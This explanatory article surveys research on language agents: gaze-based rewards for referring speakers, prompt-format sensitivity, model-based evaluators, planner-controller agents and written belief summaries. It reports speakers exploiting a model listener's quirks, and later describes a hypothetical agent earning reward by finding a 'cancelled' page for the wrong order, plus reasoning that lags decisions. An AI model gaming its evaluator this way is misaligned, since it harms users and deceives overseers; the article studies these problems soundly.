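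After one round of training, the success rate with human listeners rose from 58.9% to 69.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 67.1% on the same scenes. In a smaller evaluation, training by comparing the two balls reached 69.2%, while rewarding only successes reached 65.6%. Training on human listeners' picks worked slightly better than training on picks by another copy of LLaVA-1.5, which reached 66.7%.

The model used the listener's viewpoint in 20.6% of the descriptions analysed, up from 3.2%. Its descriptions also shrank from 61 tokens to 16, about the human average, although length was not part of the reward. People succeeded in 90.6% of the scenes, still far more than the model.

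### Rewards from predicted gaze

A listener's pick shows how well the whole description worked, but not which words helped. Eye movements give more detail because people search a scene while they listen. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) used predicted eye movements to reward a speaker word by word. Their speaker was Molmo, a vision-language model with public weights. It received a photograph with a box around the target and had to describe the target to a listener who couldn't see the box.

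To build the training listener, they trained another copy of Molmo on 16,982 eye-tracking records of people looking at photographs while hearing descriptions. They matched each word to the last point the person looked at before the next word, if there was one, allowing 0.2 seconds for the person to process the sound. The model reads a description one word at a time and predicts where a person would look after each word. Its final predicted point landed on the target in 84.4% of new cases, compared with 66.7% for an earlier gaze model. But every record came from someone who had found the target, so the training data had no examples of a listener who misunderstood.

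Wright and Suhr tried four reward functions. "Last-point hit" gives every word a 1 if the gaze ends on the target, and "any hit" does so if the gaze lands there at any point. "Before first hit" gives a 1 only to the words up to and including the one at which the gaze first reaches the target, plus the marker that ends the description. The fourth function, "shaping", rewards each word for bringing the gaze closer:

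rₜ = (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / d₀

Here dₜ is the distance between the gaze and the target after word t, and d₀ is the distance at the start.

In an invented example, a photograph shows several bowls, and the speaker says "small bowl left with red sauce". The listener's gaze starts 200 pixels from the target bowl and reaches it at the third word. It then moves to a red napkin and back to the bowl.

| Word | Distance from target | Before first hit | Shaping |
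|---|---|---|---|
| small | 200 pixels | 1 | 0 |
| bowl | 100 pixels | 1 | 0.5 |
| left | 0 pixels | 1 | 0.5 |
| with | 0 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| red | 50 pixels | 0 | −0.25 |
| sauce | 0 pixels | 0 | 0.25 |
| End marker | 0 pixels | 1 | 0 |

The last-point hit and any hit rewards would both give a 1 to every row, including the three words the listener didn't need, "with red sauce". The before first hit reward gives those words a 0. Wright and Suhr also rescale the rewards in each batch to run from −1 to 1, which turns these zeros into penalties, so the model learns to drop the extra words and stop sooner. A further penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the descriptions from getting too short. Without it, descriptions trained with before first hit shrank to one or two tokens.

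For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained other speakers with an ordinary copy of Molmo as the listener. Its task was to point to the object the speaker was describing. In one version it pointed once, after the full description. In the others it pointed after each word, so that the researchers could use the same reward functions without predicting gaze.

They then tested the speakers on people, using 200 images from each of four test sets. A computer voice read each description aloud, and three people clicked on what they thought it meant. A description succeeded if at least two clicked inside the target box.

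| Speaker | Success with people | Average words | Seconds to find target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze, any hit | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze, last-point hit | 77.7% | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaze, shaping | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gaze, before first hit | 73.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| No gaze, final success only | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| No gaze, any hit | 85.0% | 24.4 | 11.3 |
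| No gaze, shaping | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| No gaze, before first hit | 66.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The main gains, from 75.2% to 80.0% success and from 15.4 to 4.0 words, came from two different speakers. The most successful gaze-trained speaker used 9.5 words, and the one that used 4.0 was hardly more successful than the original model. Training without gaze led to higher success but longer descriptions.

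Much of the brevity seems to come from rewarding each word separately. With shaping, the speaker trained without gaze was nearly as brief and as successful as the one trained with it. Gaze made a bigger difference with "before first hit", where the speaker trained without it became too terse and succeeded only 66.8% of the time.

### Does a model listener teach habits that work on people?

A speaker trained with a model listener can learn to exploit that listener's quirks, as some of Wright and Suhr's speakers did. The one trained with shaping but no gaze put extra spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of words, which garbled the computer voice. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the target. Another speaker occasionally produced bare coordinates, which Molmo can interpret but people can't.

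The human evaluation partly resolves this worry, because the people who clicked had no role in the training. The any-hit speaker's improvement to 80.0% therefore can't come only from a private code between two models. With the automatic listener, the "before first hit with gaze" method gave the best balance of success and length, but people understood its descriptions slightly less often than those of the untrained model. This is probably because the method also rewards words when the gaze merely passes over the target. After first reaching the target, the predicted gaze stayed there only 37% of the time.

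But Wright and Suhr measured clicks, not eye movements, so their test can't show that people look where the model predicts. This matters most for long machine-written descriptions, because the gaze model learned only from human-written ones. The test also doesn't show that a speaker could learn from the gaze of real users, who would adapt to the agent, unlike the training listener.

The method may also need tuning for each model. When Wright and Suhr applied the same settings to two other speaker models, the results were mixed. With shaping and gaze, LLaVA-1.5's success rate with an automatic listener fell from 28.3% to 20.5%.

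### How short should a description be?

A simpler way to get shorter descriptions is to penalize the speaker for every token. Wright and Suhr added this penalty to the version that rewards only final success. With the automatic listener, this speaker succeeded 61.1% of the time and averaged 9.5 words, while the any-hit speaker trained on gaze succeeded 51.8% of the time and averaged 8.9. Training on about 88 human-written descriptions gave nearly the same success rate, 60.3%, with an average of only 3.3 words.

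These comparisons weaken the practical case for gaze, although Wright and Suhr did not set out to show that it gives the best results. They didn't test either alternative on people, and the untrained speaker scored only 45.7% with the automatic listener, compared with 75.2% with people. The advantage of gaze is that nobody has to set a per-word penalty or write example descriptions for the speaker, but it does require collecting eye-tracking data.

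Forming conventions also seems to require some pressure to be brief. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) trained models to play repeated reference games with people. Models rewarded only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer over a game, while models rewarded for both success and brevity became more successful and briefer as they played. This is consistent with GPT-5's 56-word descriptions, since GPT-5 isn't penalized for extra words.

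The right balance depends on how serious a mistake would be. A listener who can easily try again may prefer four words and an occasional wrong pick, while someone directing a robot near a hot stove should probably use eighteen. In conversation, people don't have to decide in advance. Blue could risk saying "up here" because Orange could ask "Where?", which listeners couldn't do in either of Suhr's training experiments.

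## What would make such an agent reliable?

In the abstract for the March 2025 Sonoma talk, Suhr described agents that improve through automatic evaluation and interaction with people, then warned that large models have "fundamental limitations". One is that arbitrary design decisions, such as the choice of separators or multiple-choice labels, can greatly change what a model does. The MIT CSAIL abstract describes a different problem, which is that web text doesn't adequately teach a model to follow instructions in an embodied environment. More training in the environment could fix that, but a robot that has learned to fetch mugs would still be unreliable if replacing a colon with a dash made it fetch the wrong one.

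### Formats that should not matter

The warning draws on *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi, Suhr and colleagues (2023). A prompt often consists of a few solved examples and a new question, all in a format such as "Passage: … Answer: …". The researchers wrote a grammar that generates other plausible formats. It can capitalize a label, change the character after it, change the spacing between parts, or number the options differently. The words of the labels, questions and examples stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the format.

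They measured sensitivity as the spread between the best and worst of these equivalent formats p₁, p₂, and so on:

spread = max accuracy(pᵢ) − min accuracy(pᵢ)

With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't eliminate the problem. Format could also change which model scored higher. When one LLaMA-2 model beat another by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

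Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but somewhat newer ones had the same weakness. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the solved examples in the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this moved the scores of three small models from 2024 by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", though the score with "?" was unusually low, since its average over 30 characters was 69.3%.

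Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mainly checked which valid answer a model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared that method with using another language model to grade written answers. On a set of science questions, switching to the second method reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across 12 prompts from 0.28 to 0.005. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also found that much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether a program could extract the answer.

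This is a good objection to the largest numbers, but it applies less to agents than to chatbots. A person can understand an oddly formatted answer, but a robot won't move if the right command is in a format its software can't read. The average can also stay steady across prompts while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was correct.

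For more recent models, the effect of prompt format seems to depend on the task. Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Format made little difference to how well they followed long lists of rules, partly because no model ever satisfied all the rules when given 80 at once. But format mattered a lot when the models had to recall facts from very long texts. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats, and no format was best for every model.

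A similar problem occurs with images. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), including Suhr, tested nine models on questions about marked points in photographs, such as which of two points is closer to the camera. Changing the style of the markers moved accuracy by up to 21%. On one depth test, replacing circular markers with squares dropped a small model, InternVL3-8B, from fourth place to eighth. Larger labels raised it to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

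The rise to third place came from about one more correct answer on a test of roughly 100 questions, so it means little. The fall was about 13 points. Feng and colleagues also built a much larger test, on which every model's accuracy still changed significantly with at least one marker style. Their results are relevant to Suhr's experiments because the speaker that learned from predicted gaze also received its target as a box drawn on a photograph.

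### A model that checks the agent's work

Testing an agent in many formats requires checking whether it succeeded each time, which is slow for people to do. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), Pan, Zhang and colleagues, including Suhr, used other models to do this checking. Their evaluator decides whether the agent completed the task based on the user's instruction, the agent's actions and, in most of the experiments, only the final screenshot.

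In one version of the evaluator, the vision-language model GPT-4V processes the screenshot directly. In the other, a smaller model describes the screenshot and a language model processes the description. The researchers withheld the instruction from the describing model because it otherwise tended to add details that the task called for but the screenshot didn't show. They compared the evaluator's verdicts with hand-written checks for website tasks and with human judgements for Android phone tasks.

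| Evaluator | Agreement on websites | Agreement on Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Descriptions read by GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Descriptions read by Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |

The website figures are less impressive than they look. The agent completed only about 15% of those tasks, so an evaluator that always answered "failed" would have been right about 85% of the time. The Android figures are more informative because they cover three agents and human demonstrators, whose success rates varied much more. About 36% of the human demonstrations failed, so demonstrations are not a perfect standard either.

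An agent's performance when it acts on the verdicts is better evidence. On the websites, if the evaluator marked an attempt as failed, the agent had to reflect on its mistakes and try again, up to three times. With GPT-4V as the evaluator, this raised the success rate from 15.6% to about 20%, a relative increase of 29%.

Pan and colleagues also used the evaluator's verdicts for training. They had an agent attempt 80 tasks on a simulated iPhone, kept only the steps that the evaluator marked as helpful, and trained the agent to imitate them. On 52 new tasks, its successes rose from 8 to 14. Training on all its steps raised them to 11, so the filtering accounted for about half the gain. In a larger experiment on Android, successes on 96 tasks rose from 15 to 26 with the filter and to about 19 without it.

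Suhr and others soon extended this approach. DigiRL (2024) trained agents to control phones through reinforcement learning, using a model's verdicts as rewards. SWE-Gym (2024) gave software agents more than 2,000 real programming tasks to train on, with tests to check their code.

### What if the checker is wrong?

The harm from an evaluator's mistake depends on how the agent uses the verdict. When the verdict decides whether the agent retries a task, Pan and colleagues found it worse to reject a success than to accept a failure, because an agent that had to redo a finished task nearly always spoiled it. The opposite is probably true in training, where rejecting a success loses one good example but accepting a failure gives the agent a bad one to imitate.

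Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because the agent searches for whatever the evaluator rewards. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel an order, and the evaluator sees only the last screen. The agent could earn its reward by finding a page that says "cancelled", even if the page concerns a different order. This resembles the speakers that learned to exploit a simulated listener, but here the error would affect a real user's account. The evaluator can also reach a correct verdict through wrong reasoning, as it did in about 10% of the correct verdicts that Pan and colleagues examined.

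Code tests are harder to game than a model's evaluation of a screenshot, though an agent can still write code that handles only the tested cases. Pan and colleagues hoped their evaluators would "supplement, rather than supplant" human oversight. Such oversight requires people to understand what an agent is trying to do, which is difficult if they see only a stream of clicks or movements.

### Orders in words

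One way to make an agent's intentions visible is to have one part instruct another in plain language. Tang, Allen and colleagues, including Suhr, built such a system in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026). A slow planner, an ordinary vision-language model, looks at the scene and writes a short instruction, such as "Mine stone blocks with a wooden pickaxe". While the planner works on the next instruction, a fast controller turns the current one into individual movements and signals when it has finished.

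The controller is a much smaller network, which learns to predict how its environment will change and practises on those predictions. It first has to learn what instructions mean, and nobody demonstrates this to it. Instead, the researchers take stretches of up to 20 steps from its own past behaviour and show them to GPT-4o, which writes an instruction that would have led to those actions. The controller then learns to repeat its actions when given that instruction. For an instruction x and the controller's internal state sₜ at each step, training reduces

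−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, x)

This makes every action aₜ in the stretch more probable after x. The researchers label about half of the stored behaviour this way, and the controller also learns from the environment's ordinary rewards. Kojima, Suhr and Artzi labelled data in a similar way when they paired a failed instruction with the path the person actually walked.

The content of the labels matters. In Minecraft, where the score reflects progress towards finding a diamond, a controller trained on instructions written by a model scored 11.1, while one trained on random strings scored 8.3, about the same as one trained without instructions.

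Tang and colleagues tested the system in seven game environments, the last three of which involve several agents. Each row below has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Environment | GPT-4o acting directly | Controller alone | GPT-4o with controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 670 | 809 | 891 |
| Minecraft (finding a diamond) | 10.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| Crafter (survival) | 8.7 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| DeepMind Lab (mazes) | 56 | 67 | 76 |
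| Overcooked (cooking) | 180.4 | 170.2 | 193.2 |
| Pico Park (puzzles) | 50.3 | 30.7 | 70.1 |
| MindCraft (building and cooking) | 50.2 | 40.0 | 70.2 |

The comparison with GPT-4o alone is somewhat uneven, because the controller had been trained in each environment and GPT-4o hadn't. That training can't fully explain the advantage, though, since the combination also beat the trained controller alone in every environment. The benefit was largest in Pico Park and MindCraft, where agents have to coordinate. The main drawback is that each environment needs its own controller. In an early trial, one controller trained for all of them did about 10% worse in Minecraft.

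One of the researchers watched the results in three of the seven environments and judged that the controllers carried out 92.8% of instructions on average, with a range of 86% to 97% across environments and planners. The controllers most often failed on vague instructions, such as "explore a bit more". GPT-5.5 agreed with the researcher's verdict in 93.2% of cases, but Tang and colleagues call this a sanity check, not a substitute for several independent judges.

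In 96 of the 100 Overcooked failures that the researchers examined, the planners had given two agents nearly the same job. Only three involved a controller failing to follow its instruction. The planners could send each other messages but still didn't divide the work properly. Suhr says people use language for this kind of coordination.

### Beliefs in words

An instruction shows what the planner wants, but not what it takes to be true. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, again with Suhr, had agents write that down too. After each step, the agent updates a short summary of what it knows. It then chooses its next action from that summary and the task instructions, without seeing the earlier history. If bₜ is the summary at step t, o is an observation and x is the task, the two stages are

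bₜ ~ π(· | x, bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

aₜ ~ π(· | x, bₜ)

In a word-guessing game, for example, the summary might be that the secret word starts with G and has no E. The agent can then forget the guesses it learned this from. That saves memory and could help with very long inputs, where Eliav found that models are sensitive to format.

Across five tasks, the saving came with a drop in success of as much as 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the same models when they could see everything. Sometimes an agent left out something important, drew a wrong conclusion, or recorded an event that had never happened. Once an error was in the summary, the agent carried it forward. It could correct itself if a later observation contradicted the error, but by then it might have wasted too many turns.

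Lidayan and colleagues therefore rewarded good summaries as well as good results. In a game where the model guesses a three-character code, they could calculate exactly which characters were still possible and check the summary against them. A small model trained this way made 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 without the extra reward and 9.7 with the full history.

Few real tasks have a correct summary to check against. For a programming task with a simulated user, the researchers instead rewarded summaries from which the model could reconstruct the user's latest message. The resulting code passed 47.9% of tests, up from 45.5% but short of the 51.9% achieved with the full history. When the agent had to answer up to 16 questions by searching a database, the researchers penalized long summaries. The agent then did 40% better than an earlier memory system while using a third less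 memory.

### What a person can check

Written beliefs and instructions let a person find the source of a mistake and perhaps correct it in time. If the kitchen robot writes "the chipped mug is on the table" when the mug is by the window, its belief is wrong. If the belief is right but the planner's instruction names the wrong mug, the plan is at fault. If the instruction is also right, the problem lies in the controller. Tang and colleagues' analysis of Overcooked depended on separating planning errors from controller errors.

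ABBEL offers more than an ordinary explanation, because the agent can use only the parts of its history that are in the summary. But a readable summary may be false, and the agent may not act on it sensibly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model finding its way through a simple grid. They describe three cases in which it walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases were selected and come from one model, so they don't show how common the problem is.

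The same experiment suggests that a model's written reasoning can lag behind its decision. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points and made it choose a direction. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a clear decision, it usually did so hundreds of tokens later. Someone reading along to catch a bad decision might therefore see it late.

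Tang and colleagues' controller can act without an instruction, guided by the rewards it learned from, and it keeps following an old instruction until the next arrives. In Minecraft, a new instruction took about 51 steps to arrive after the controller had signalled that it was finished. An optional mode prevents the controller from acting unless it has an unfinished instruction. A robot in that mode would act only on its planner's instructions, but it would have to stand still whenever the planner was slow to send a new one.
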